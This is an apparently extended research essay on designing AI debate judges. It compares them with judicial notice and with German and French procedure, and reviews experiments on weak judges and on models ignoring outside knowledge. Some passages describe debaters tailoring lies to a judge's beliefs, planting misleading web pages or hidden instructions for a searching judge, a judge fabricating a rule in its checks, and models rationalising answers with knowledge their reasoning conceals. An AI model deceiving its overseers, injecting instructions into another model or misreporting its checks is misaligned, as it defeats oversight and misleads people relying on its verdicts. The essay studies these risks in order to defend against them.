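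In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the D.C. Court of Appeals overturned Ross's conviction by two votes to one. Judge Shanker wrote for the majority that people deciding a case can apply common sense to the evidence but can't use it to replace missing evidence. To show how common sense can go wrong, he cited a government web page saying that the air under trees can be 25°F cooler than the air above nearby blacktop, and suggested that the inside of Ross's car might therefore have been only 73°F. He added that he was not vouching for the figure and that testing at trial might have debunked it. Testing probably would have, which strengthens his warning. The estimate is for outdoor air, not the air inside a car, and the dissenting judge thought the video showed the car facing the sun with hardly any shade.

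Judge Deahl, dissenting, wrote that people who decide cases may draw on what they already know, since they are not "tabula rasa bots" limited to the trial evidence. He checked his common sense by asking ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car under these conditions. It answered yes, and his three law clerks also got an unequivocal yes when they asked it the same question. He compared this with an older case in which the court had overturned a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for about five hours at around 25°F. ChatGPT's answer about that case came down to "it depends".

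The majority replied by asking ChatGPT about the car in another earlier case, where the court had held that common sense could not establish that a stolen ten-year-old Dodge was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT estimated its value at $3,000 to $5,000. Deahl then asked whether the car was worth more than $1,000 *beyond a reasonable doubt*, and ChatGPT said that this depended on things like its mileage and condition. Judge Howard, who joined the majority, approved of both sides' use of ChatGPT because neither had let it make the decision.

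Deahl acknowledged that ChatGPT also gets right facts that hardly anyone knows, such as that the forty-first element is niobium, and this is the main weakness of using it to identify common knowledge. He still thought its answer useful, because a belief is somewhat more likely to be common knowledge if it is true and much less likely if it is false. An AI judge deciding whether "everyone knows" something has the same difficulty, because it has no direct way to tell which of the facts it has learned are generally known.

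The four matching answers about the dog are also weaker evidence than they look, because they all came from the same system and would share any mistake it makes. The Dodge answers depended on how the judges worded the question. The judges exchanged these answers in their opinions, after the lawyers had finished arguing. If Ross's lawyer had been able to respond, he or she might have asked ChatGPT about a car with four open windows under a tree.

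### The mathematics judge's rule

The judge that Kenton and colleagues (2026) used in their training experiments follows a rule of this kind. Undergraduate facts need no proof but advanced results do, and the judge decides which is which. This resembles the part of Rule 201 about generally known facts, except that the facts must be known among mathematics graduates rather than among people who live near the court.

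The rule is sensible because Alice might invent a theorem and the judge can't look it up. But under the same prompt, Alice wins if her final answer is correct, so the two instructions conflict when she reaches the right number with a real but advanced theorem. A judge that follows the stricter instruction will then give the win to Bob.

The rule lacks any form of notice. The standard prompts for Alice and Bob don't mention it. Only the prompt that Kenton and colleagues wrote to make Alice argue for wrong answers tells her not to cite outside results without proof. The judge also classifies each result silently, when it gives its verdict. In the longer format, Alice can answer Bob's criticism, but she won't learn of the judge's doubts about her theorem unless Bob happens to raise the same ones. If the judge said, "I regard this lemma as advanced, so please prove it", she could supply the proof.

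### A notice procedure for an AI judge

A notice-and-reply judge could work through these steps after the debaters' last statements:

1. **State the fact.** The judge writes down, in one sentence, any fact from outside the record that would change its verdict.
2. **Classify it.** The fact may be general and stable, general but liable to change, or specific to this case.
3. **Show it to both debaters** at the same time.
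4. **Hear replies.** Each debater writes one short reply without seeing the other's, and may quote sources that the judge can verify.
5. **Rule.** The judge may rely on a stable fact unless a reply gives it good reason for doubt. It needs some confirmation that a changeable fact is still true. It should use a fact about this case only if the record or a verified source supports it.
6. **Log everything**, including the verdict the judge would have given without the fact.

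In the leap-year debate, the judge remembers the rule for century years and announces it as a stable fact. Alice may protest that 2100 is divisible by 4. Bob, who had missed this point, can add that February 1900 had only 28 days and quote a calendar to prove it. The judge decides for Bob, as a free-use judge would have done, but Alice has had a chance to object and both debaters know why she lost.

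In the library variant, the judge wrongly remembers that the function Alice's program calls still exists. Because software changes often, the judge announces this as a changeable fact. Alice agrees, but Bob now knows what he has to disprove and quotes the maintainers' announcement that they removed the function. The judge drops its belief and correctly decides for Bob. If Bob can't find the announcement, the judge still has nothing to confirm that its memory is up to date. It is left with two unsupported assertions, so Alice loses if she has the burden of proof.

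The classification matters most in this second debate, because a judge that classified the library function as a stable fact would have put the burden on Bob, and he would have lost without the announcement.

### What the replies are worth

The earlier error model can show how good the replies have to be. As before, *u* is the share of debates in which a decisive falsehood goes unchallenged, *k* is the judge's chance of catching it, and *e* is its chance of wrongly overriding the right side in the other debates. Now suppose that replies correct a share *r* of the judge's wrong interventions, and talk it out of a share *s* of its right ones. The error rate is:

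Notice and reply: *u*(1 − (1 − *s*)*k*) + (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*)*e*

Take *u* = 0.10, *k* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.08, for which a record-only judge has an error rate of 0.100 and a free-use judge 0.112. If replies correct 70 percent of the wrong interventions and undo 10 percent of the right ones, the result is:

0.10 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.6) + 0.90 × 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.046 + 0.0216 ≈ 0.068

The judge would intervene in 13.2 percent of debates. Only 45 percent of those interventions are right before the replies, compared with 71 percent of the ones that remain after them. When *s* is 10 percent, replies need to correct only a quarter of the wrong interventions for this judge to match the record-only judge.

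These numbers are invented, and the advantage disappears if the judge handles replies badly:

| How the judge handles replies | *r* | *s* | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually tells good replies from bad | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.068 |
| Hardly ever backs down | 0.1 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Backs down too easily | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.098 |
| Backs down half the time, right or wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.106 |

The last judge's error rate is exactly halfway between those of free use and the record alone, so it does no better than choosing between them by coin toss. The procedure therefore needs a judge that can tell a good objection from a bad one. This is easier than knowing the fact itself, particularly when the objection comes with a verified quotation, but a judge can't be assumed to do it well. Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train a critic to convince their judge of the truth. The critic improved only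 slowly, and one explanation they suggest is that the judge was too unlikely to change its first assessment.

### Where the procedure could fail

The hardest case is a false belief that the judge holds confidently, since the judge may classify it as stable and then dismiss the debaters' replies. The civil version of Rule 201 would be dangerous here because nobody can bring evidence against a fact once the judge has noticed it. Keeping every noticed fact open to rebuttal helps only if one of the debaters knows the belief is false. If both debaters are copies of the model used to build the judge, they may share the belief and raise no objection, so the judge should not treat silence as confirmation.

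The judge may also rely on a fact without announcing it, as human judges often do without realising. With the numbers above, a judge that announces a random selection of its interventions and makes the rest silently has to announce more than 27 percent of them to do better than a record-only judge. The selection is unlikely to be random, though, because a judge is least likely to think of announcing the facts it takes most for granted, and some of them will be false. As a precaution, the judge could draft its verdict first, and a second model could mark every factual premise that is missing from the record and send those to the debaters. This would catch careless omissions, but not a judge whose written reasons differ from its real ones.

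Judicial notice adds little work for the debaters if the judge announces only facts that would change the verdict. If a debate normally has three rounds and a notice adds one more in 13.2 percent of debates, the debaters write only about 4 percent more on average. The judge's workload grows more, because it has to reach a verdict both with and without its own knowledge to find out which facts matter.

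Notices also show debaters what the judge believes. Within a single debate, Alice learns which fact the judge is about to use against her and can tailor a lie to it. Requiring verifiable sources for changeable facts limits this, but she can still argue that a true and stable fact doesn't apply. A debater that loses to a free-use judge learns only that it lost, but notices could let Alice learn, over many training debates, which falsehoods the judge recognises and switch to others. If that reduced *k* from 0.6 to 0.2, the error rate would rise from 0.068 to about 0.104, slightly worse than ignoring the judge's knowledge.

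A designer could have separate copies of the debaters write the replies and keep those exchanges out of training. The debaters in training would then have to infer the judge's beliefs from its verdicts, as they do with a free-use judge. If the same false belief keeps appearing in the log, the designer can also correct the judge before the debaters learn to exploit it.

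## Judges who investigate for themselves

Notice and reply lets the debaters correct what a judge remembers, but it gives the judge no way to find out anything new. In the library debate, the judge knew its memory might be out of date and had to rely on Bob to find the maintainers' announcement. An inquiring judge could have searched for the announcement, or run Alice's program and seen it crash.

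Continental Europe's reputation for judges who investigate for themselves is mostly wrong for civil cases, such as disputes over contracts and accidents. In the usual picture, an inquisitorial judge takes charge of a case, investigates the facts and decides.

### What German and French judges may do

Bernstein, in *Whose Advantage After All?*, calls the idea of the German civil judge as an investigator "a chimera". The parties supply the facts. If one side alleges something and the other doesn't specifically deny it, the judge must normally accept it, even if she believes it is false. She can't call a witness whom neither party has named, and she may question witnesses only about the facts that the party calling them set out in advance. She can order an expert report or inspect an object on her own initiative. Beyond that, her power lies in deciding which of the named witnesses to hear, asking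 most of the questions and stopping once she has heard enough. Italian civil judges can't introduce facts either, according to Cavallini in *Borrowed Robes*.

In *The German Advantage Revisited*, Bohlander, writing as a German judge, gives the example of a man who sues over a damaged Mercedes. The man names witnesses to prove who was driving and who owned the car, but offers no evidence of what the repairs cost. The court hears none of his witnesses and dismisses the claim, because he would lose even if they all told the truth.

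But the judge would normally have to warn him first. Section 139 of the German Code of Civil Procedure requires judges to discuss the important facts and legal issues with the parties and to point out gaps. *Raising Points of Law on the Courts' Own Motion?* (Fekete, 2014) explains that a judge may base a decision on a point that a party overlooked or thought insignificant, but only after pointing it out and giving the parties a chance to comment. The judge must give such hints in the presence of both sides and record them in the case file.

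Appeals courts enforce this duty, sometimes too strictly. Bohlander describes a witness who testified that he knew nothing about the case and had no idea why the court had summoned him. The judge dismissed the claim. The appeals court sent the case back because the judge should have questioned the witness more thoroughly about whether he really knew nothing.

Other German courts do investigate. Criminal judges can call witnesses nobody has named, and they need not believe a confession. Administrative courts, which hear disputes between citizens and public authorities over matters such as building permits, must establish the facts on their own initiative. The parties' statements and requests for evidence do not bind them. But the Code of Administrative Court Procedure also forbids these courts to base a judgment on facts or evidence that the parties had no chance to comment on.

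French civil procedure combines the same two elements. Under article 7 of its code, a judge may not use facts from outside the debate, but may use a fact that is in the debate even if neither side has relied on it. Article 16 lets judges raise points of law themselves if they first invite the parties to comment. A provision in the reforms of the early 1970s had given judges more freedom with points of law, but France's highest administrative court struck it down in 1979, partly because it threatened each side's right to answer anything that might decide the case.

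These systems therefore give the parties a right to reply when the judge takes an active role, and American courts sometimes do the same. In *Day v. McDonough* (2006), which Cavallini discusses, the Supreme Court let a trial judge dismiss a case as filed too late even though the other side had not raised the deadline, provided the petitioner had notice and a chance to respond. The right to reply makes sense because a judge who contributes more has more chances to make mistakes the parties can't foresee.

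In the debate about the date function, article 7 would let the judge raise the April error, which neither debater has mentioned. Alice could then answer that another part of the program corrects it.

### Langbein's German advantage

John Langbein, an American legal scholar, made the best-known case for the German model in *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985). He complained mainly that American litigation is wasteful. Each side gathers evidence separately, prepares for every turn the trial might take, and then presents the same evidence again in court. A German judge takes evidence once, beginning with whatever is most likely to settle the case, and stops if it does. The court also chooses the experts, so it doesn't have to pick between two specialists whom the parties hired for their opinions. Langbein still wanted advocates, and in his account German lawyers suggest theories,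 name witnesses and add questions of their own.

Ronald Allen and three co-authors replied in 1988. By Bohlander's summary, they thought a judge who runs the inquiry would prejudge the case, and they doubted that any court could know at the outset which issue would decide it. They also pointed out that German judges dictate summaries of testimony in their own words, and can nudge a witness towards a version that fits the judge's view. Bohlander answers part of this from experience. A judge can work out where to begin from the rules on who must prove what, before any witness has spoken, although the decisive issue may change as evidence comes in.

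Gross (1987), in *The American Advantage*, accepts that German litigation is cheaper and faster, but not that it is more accurate, because there is rarely outside evidence of who was right and most disputes never reach a judgment in either country. He defends the American system on the grounds that slow, expensive litigation discourages people from suing. That defence does not apply to AI debate, where the designer wants the questions answered. His doubt about accuracy matters more, and designers of AI debate can address it by testing judges who investigate and judges who decide only on the arguments presented on the same questions with known answers.

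In *Reducing Disparities in Civil Procedure Systems* (2022), Cavallini and Cirillo say they think neither system is superior. They see the two partly converging as American judges manage cases more actively.

When judges investigate for themselves, the parties may investigate less. Bohlander reports that German lawyers tend to assume the court will tell them if it needs more evidence. In his time as a judge, no lawyer had looked for evidence that the client didn't already know about. If AI debaters respond in the same way, some of what an inquiring judge finds will be evidence they would otherwise have found themselves.

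### Two advocates or one investigator

Economists have asked when a decision-maker learns more from two opposed advocates than from one neutral investigator. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argue that the answer depends on how the investigators are paid.

Suppose a council must decide whether to widen a road, narrow it or leave it alone. There may be good evidence for widening and, separately, good evidence for narrowing. If both exist, or neither does, the road should stay as it is. Looking into either case takes an investigator £1,200 worth of effort and turns up evidence with probability *x*. The council can't observe the investigator's effort, so it can base pay only on its final decision.

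A single investigator must earn nothing when the road stays as it is, or he could collect his fee without looking. If he looks into one side, the council changes the road with probability *x*. If he looks into both, it does so with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*), because two successful searches cancel out. The second search therefore raises his chance of a bonus by only *x*(1 − 2*x*). With *x* = 0.3, that is 12 percentage points, so the bonus must be £10,000 to cover the £1,200 cost of the second search. He then earns £4,200 on average for work that costs him £2,400. If *x* is one half or more, no bonus will persuade him to do both searches.

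Hiring two advocates avoids this conflict. One earns a bonus only if the council widens the road, and the other only if it narrows it. If both search, each wins with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An advocate without evidence never wins, so a bonus of about £5,700 is enough to make each of them search. The council then pays £2,400 on average for the same two searches.

AI debaters trained on verdicts are in this position, since their reward depends on the decision and not on how hard they investigated. The model is therefore a good argument for having two debaters, but it doesn't show that the judge should be passive. An AI judge usually gets no reward for reaching one verdict rather than another, and a designer can train it by directly rewarding correct verdicts on questions with known answers.

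Hyun Song Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) leaves effort aside and compares the two procedures by what the decision-maker can infer from silence. As in Milgrom and Roberts's model, the parties can withhold evidence but not forge it. Shin finds that two parties can be more useful than an investigator who is, on average, as well informed as they are.

A simplified example shows where the advantage comes from. A buyer says a machine was faulty on delivery and the seller says it was sound, and each is equally likely to be right. The seller tested the machine, so if it was sound, he can prove it 90 percent of the time. If it was faulty, the buyer can prove it only 50 percent of the time. A neutral investigator discovers the truth 70 percent of the time either way and has to guess in the rest, so the investigator is wrong in 15 percent of cases. An arbitrator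 who hears the parties can rule against the seller whenever nobody proves anything, because a seller with a sound machine would probably have proved it. The arbitrator is wrong only when the machine was sound and the seller lacked proof, which is 5 percent of cases.

If both parties could prove a true claim 70 percent of the time, the arbitrator would also err in 15 percent of cases. The advantage in this example comes from placing the burden of proof on the better-informed party. Two copies of the same model are about equally well informed, so AI debate often can't gain this advantage. Some claims, such as the claim that a program has a bug, are easier to prove than others no matter who makes them. But an investigator working alone can also treat a search that finds no bug as evidence that there isn't one.

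### Students playing lawyers

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), a companion to the 1972 experiment on judges' expectations, Lind, Thibaut and Walker tested whether advocates search harder for facts than neutral investigators do. Students played lawyers in a simulated case and could spend experimental resources on investigating the facts. Some represented a client, and others worked for the court. When the first facts looked bad, the students representing a client spent more on further investigation than those working for the court.

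The drawback of the extra effort was that the side with the weaker case searched harder, so the evidence that reached the judge looked more evenly balanced than the facts were. A judge of an AI debate who counts the good points on each side could also think the two cases are closer than they are.

Gross thinks we can learn little about real courts from such experiments, because students lack a trained lawyer's skill at building a case and a trained judge's skill at resisting first impressions. This is a fair criticism of the comparison between countries, but it does less to weaken the narrower finding that people search harder when their side is losing.

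Block, Parker and colleagues compared the two procedures more directly in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000). They varied whether the parties or the judge controlled the questioning, and who knew about a hidden fact. When one party knew the fact and the other had no hint of it, questioning by the judge was better at revealing it, but when the other party had a hint, questioning by the parties was better.

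For AI debate, this suggests dividing the questioning between the judge and the opponent according to what the opponent is likely to know. If Alice lies about chemistry, her opponent Bob, a copy of the same model, will usually know enough to challenge her. If only Alice has read a file or kept a log of her own actions, Bob may not know what to ask for, and a judge who asks her for the log could help more than another rebuttal.

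### Asking, solving, running and searching

Questioning the debaters is the mildest way for a judge to investigate, and so far there is little sign that it helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that letting judges ask questions between rounds had no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary experiments, which agrees with what Khan and colleagues found. A judge who doesn't know where an argument's weakness lies may ask about the wrong thing.

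A judge can also try to solve the problem alone and compare its answer with the debaters'. This is useful if the judge is good at the task, but debate is meant for tasks the judge isn't good at. It also has the same problem as free use, since the debaters can't correct a mistake in a solution they never see.

Running code gives the judge evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In the leap-year debate, the judge could run Alice's function for February 2100 and compare the result with a standard calendar program. But the judge has to run the right version on the right inputs, and the test can be wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes debates on BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks. The transcripts exposed mismatches between the tasks' specifications and their tests.

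Searching can answer far more questions, but less reliably. A search would probably have found the library maintainers' announcement, along with old tutorials that still recommend the missing function.

### Five pairs of models

The most detailed evidence on judges who check things for themselves comes from the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided for itself whether to agree and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The experiments compared this with open consultancy, where the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the answer must match a hidden grid exactly.

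The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. Each F1 score combines how often the judge was right when choosing that category with the share of that category's solutions the judge found. If 70 percent of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 70 percent accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41 percent.

The last two columns below give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did its own checking.

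| Debater and judge | Task | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points | Checking in consultancy | Checking in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
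| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three pairings substantially, but the gains for the last two were statistically indistinguishable from zero. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, mainly because consultancy did better. The original prompt had encouraged scepticism, which made the judge reject many more correct solutions without catching many more wrong ones.

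In the three successful pairings, debate cut the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the rate at which they rejected correct ones. This is valuable for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the behaviour that produced it.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a programming problem that asks for a tree, a branching structure of *n* points, whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's program treated the request as impossible only if *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and a trivial case, then approved the program. When a critic was present, it pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. The judge worked this out for itself, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the true minimum was 5, and rejected the program.

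In another debate, a critic correctly objected that a program failed when *n* was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that included this case, but credited the program with a special rule for it that did not exist. The judge dismissed the objection with high confidence, although running the program once would have exposed the error.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed, so that advantage wasn't enough. In those two, the critic classified solutions about as well as the judge did alone, so the judge had little to learn from it.

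Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as the researchers acknowledge. The two conditions, a critic better than the judge and a judge that checks, also held or failed together in every pairing, so the experiments can't show how much each one matters. The pairings that benefited were also the most capable ones.

Some of the success may have come from following the critic. In the successful pairings, a judge who saw the critic's argument scored within 3 points of the critic. Either careful checking of a good critic or simple deference could produce this result. The transcripts are more consistent with checking, but the rates in the table come only from correct verdicts.

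These judges investigated without leaving the record. They had the problem and the proposed solution in front of them and added reasoning, which even a record-only judge may do. The results therefore support a judge who tests disputed claims, but they provide no evidence on judges who search for outside facts and little on judges who raise their own issues. The critic also differed from an ordinary advocate because it was free to agree. It had no reason to make a weak objection look strong, and in that respect it was closer to a court-appointed expert than to a hired lawyer.

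### What can go wrong with an inquiry

Fuller worried that someone who investigates a dispute will settle on a familiar explanation too soon. Gross calls this a reasonable guess but thinks the opposite may be just as likely, because an active judge, unlike a passive one, can test a first impression. He notes that good doctors learn to distrust their first diagnosis. For AI judges, some evidence supports Fuller's worry. In the tree problem, the judge's own checks all stayed within the proposer's view of the task, and on the ARC puzzles, judges' mistakes came mostly from adopting the proposer's approach. A critic with a different idea broke this pattern, so an inquiring judge should hear the critic before it starts investigating.

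Debaters can manipulate what a judge finds when it searches the web, a danger that a German judge with a list of named witnesses doesn't face. A debater who knows that the judge will search can phrase a claim so that the obvious query brings up a misleading page. A capable system with internet access might even publish that page itself, or hide instructions to the judge in it. Limiting searches to a fixed collection of trusted sources would help. The French rule would also help, because the judge would have to show both debaters what it found, and the other side could then point out problems, such as that the page is only two days old.

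Inquiry also costs money, particularly in training. Kenton and colleagues (2026) ask their judge for eight votes per debate, so a separate search for each vote would mean 800,000 searches over 100,000 debates. Searching once per debate and adding the results to the record for all eight votes would reduce that to 100,000, but the votes would then share any error in the search. Searching only in debates where a checkable claim is in dispute might reduce it to 20,000, if a fifth of debates have one. Designers may also be able to save money by removing rebuttals. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that in the pairings where debate helped, removing them changed between 1 and 6 percent of verdicts and left overall performance about the same. That result concerns verdicts on finished answers and doesn't show whether rebuttals are useful in training.

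The hardest objection is that a judge weak enough to need a debate may be too weak to investigate. The puzzle results are encouraging, because Gemini 3 Flash judged solutions much better once a critic gave it something specific to check, even though it could solve only one puzzle in eight. The two judges that gained nothing could solve more than half of their tasks, though those tasks were different. Whether a judge improved evidently did not depend on being able to solve the whole problem.

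But checking one claim settles a debate only if the verdict depends on that claim. In pilot debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the correct final answer through nonsensical steps, so a judge could expose a bad step and still have no reason to reject the answer. Research plans and long pieces of writing may have the same problem, and there is no answer key to check them against.

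Elasky and colleagues recommend testing such a judge before relying on it, by measuring on a small set of questions with known answers whether the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does alone. They would then read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The reader has to compare the judge's checks with the program, because a table of checks can look thorough even when the judge has made up an entry, as with the invented rule for *n* = 0.

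## Can a language model set aside what it knows?

The simplest way to get a record-only judge is to tell an AI model to ignore everything outside the debate. Courts give jurors a similar instruction when they hear something they shouldn't have. Appeals courts keep accepting that instruction as enough protection for defendants, according to *Can jurors disregard inadmissible evidence*, although research has found that jurors don't follow it. Many lawyers expect professional judges to do better.

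### What judges could and couldn't ignore

*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) tested this expectation on American judges at five training conferences. The judges read and decided short cases, and some received a version that also contained information the law forbids them to use.

| Forbidden information | Decision | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it |
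|---|---|---|---|
| Injured man's settlement demand of $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Injured man's settlement demand of $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Claimant's damaging admission to his lawyer | Ruled for claimant | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Sexual history of an alleged rape victim | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| Claimant's old fraud conviction | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
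| Facts that prosecutors had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What a police search turned up | Found the search justified | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession after police refused the suspect a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

When judges had to rule on whether they could use the information, the last column includes only those who ruled that they couldn't. Most of them were still influenced by it. The effect of the fraud conviction was only marginally significant. Some judges who heard the claimant's admission wrote that they would withdraw from the case.

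The judges apparently did ignore the search results and the confession. But each group had only about 50 judges, so the experiment would probably have missed a true difference of 10 percentage points. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may decide search cases by rules of thumb, such as distrusting an officer who merely says he smelled drugs. If so, a specific rule may work better than an order to forget. For example, the designer of an AI judge could tell it to treat any factual claim without a verified quotation as unproved.

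Wistrich and colleagues think the judges were mostly unable, rather than unwilling, to ignore the information. They point to the settlement demands, since no obvious sense of justice would lead a judge to award a man less because he had asked for less. Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Intentionally Biased*, argue that people often can ignore information but don't want to. In two of their experiments, about 70 percent of participants thought using the information would make them more accurate. In another, participants acted as jurors in a murder case. The evidence was weak apart from the defendant's confession in a phone call, which the police had intercepted without a warrant. Fewer participants voted guilty when the judge explained what would happen if courts allowed such searches. An AI judge might also comply better if its instructions explained that debaters can't answer a belief it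 doesn't state.

### Thirteen AI judges and a false answer key

Developers often use a language model as a judge to grade another model's answers against a reference, which the judge must treat as correct. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced true references with false ones to see whether 13 AI judges would still grade by them. If the false reference says that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers, the judge should accept "glaciers" and reject "volcanoes".

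Some false references were plausible mistakes like this one. Others were random answers of the same type, such as 126 for the number of University of California campuses (there are 10). These are some of the results on a set of science questions:

| Judge | True reference | Random false reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 78.8% |
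| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, "thinking" version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.1% |

The first column comes from the test with random swaps. In the test with plausible swaps, these five judges scored between 91.7 and 99.4 percent with true references.

Half of the answers matched the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50 percent. GPT-4o came close to doing that with random false references. It rejected 85.5 percent of the true answers, which didn't match the reference, and 86 percent of the false answers that did, presumably because they contradicted what it had learned in training. An answer had to agree with both the reference and the model's training to pass. Qwen-2.5-72B often relied on its training instead, and accepted 77 percent of the true answers that contradicted the reference. The thinking version of Qwen-3-4B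 accepted most answers that agreed with either the reference or its training.

A control experiment suggests that these judges understood the task. Lee and colleagues took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the true reference, and made the judge's answer the new reference. Accuracy was nearly the same with both references, so a judge can follow a false reference that it believes. The judges also seem to have followed the true references, even though their own answers had differed, perhaps because they did not hold those beliefs firmly. GPT-4o, for instance, had answered "secularism" where the reference was "separationism".

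Judges had more trouble following a false reference when it named a famous person or when the question concerned a fact that never changes. They did much better on fast-changing facts. A judge would therefore be quite likely to break a ban on using the calendar rule in the leap-year debate, but more likely to comply in the library debate, where its memory is out of date. This pattern is fortunate because memories of stable facts are more often right, but a judge can also be confident in a common myth.

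Lee and colleagues tried several prompts on GPT-4o. With random swaps on the science questions, its accuracy normally fell by 48.7 points. Explicitly telling it to use only the reference, and no outside knowledge, reduced the fall to 34.1 points. Showing it examples of correct grading with false references made no real difference. Asking it to reason step by step increased the fall to 66.2 points, although it helped a little with plausible swaps. The researchers read 50 explanations from cases where reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the judge openly relied on outside knowledge. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference answer was Bing Russell. The judge wrote that the reference was incorrect and the answer should be Shere Khan.

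Such conflicts are much rarer in ordinary grading. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), researchers checked 30 of an AI judge's verdicts by hand and found one error, in which the judge had used its own knowledge to accept an answer that fitted another reading of an ambiguous question.

### Do stronger models comply better?

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave six models a passage and told them to answer from it alone. All six did worse when the passage contradicted what they had learned in training. GPT-5.2, which is newer than GPT-5, had the largest gap, scoring about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that matched what it had learned. This counts against the suggestion, from GPT-5's results, that better models may solve the problem.

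GPT-5.2 also had trouble ignoring the passage. When Sun and colleagues told it to answer only from its own knowledge, it got 89.2 percent right if the passage agreed with what it knew and 33.7 percent if the passage plausibly contradicted it.

Sun and colleagues are extrapolating when they warn that the most advanced models may be more biased as judges. They tested GPT-5.2 on answering questions, but the verdicts they compared with people's came from GPT-4o. In one case, GPT-4o rejected an answer that faithfully repeated a passage recommending motor oil for toothache. Some of the gap may therefore come from models' reluctance to endorse dangerous or absurd claims.

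The two studies also set different tasks. GPT-5 only had to compare an answer with a short reference, while GPT-5.2 had to interpret a passage, write an explanation and choose between four options. Judging a debate is more like the second task, so GPT-5's near-perfect score is weak evidence that it could judge a debate only on the arguments presented.

Small differences in a task can also greatly affect whether a model sets aside what it knows. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models a written statement that contradicted a known fact, such as which country a building is in, and then asked about it. When the question named the building, Gemma-3-12B answered from memory 2.2 percent of the time. When the question showed a photograph instead, the model did so 83 percent of the time. The researchers traced this difference to timing inside the model. The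 model connects a written name with the conflicting statement early enough to suppress the steps that would normally recall the fact. It takes longer to recognise a photograph, so the suppression comes too late. The larger Gemma-3-27B showed little difference between names and photographs.

Models can also trust the information they are given too much. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) summarises research in which AI agents adopted corrupted results from software tools more than a third of the time for every tool tested. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports an experiment much like the one with settlement demands. The researchers showed eight AI judges random low scores presented as earlier evaluations, and seven gave lower scores as a result. In a related test, misleading earlier verdicts reduced accuracy by 7.8 points. A warning removed the average loss for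 GPT-4.1, with a margin of error of about 5 points, but the researchers still consider it safer to leave the earlier scores out.

### Pretending not to know the future

Researchers who want to test a model's forecasting on past events sometimes tell it to use only knowledge from before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether this works. They gave nine models more than 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use nothing they had learned about events after 2022. Some of the events happened before the models' training data ended, and others happened after. A model that set its knowledge aside should forecast both groups about equally well.

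The instruction closed only 48 percent of the gap between the two sets. It closed 91 percent for business questions but 33 percent for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the models' training data contains so much about elections and wars.

The later events might have been harder to predict, so Li and colleagues compared the models on questions from the last three months of 2024, whose outcomes DeepSeek-V3.2 could have read about in training but GPT-5.1 could not. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On events that neither could have known about, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23. DeepSeek's advantage in late 2024 therefore probably came from knowing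 what had happened.

Models trained to reason at length had larger gaps than the others, but 98.8 percent of their written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff date. A model that knows who won an election can easily make a plausible case for that result from earlier polls.

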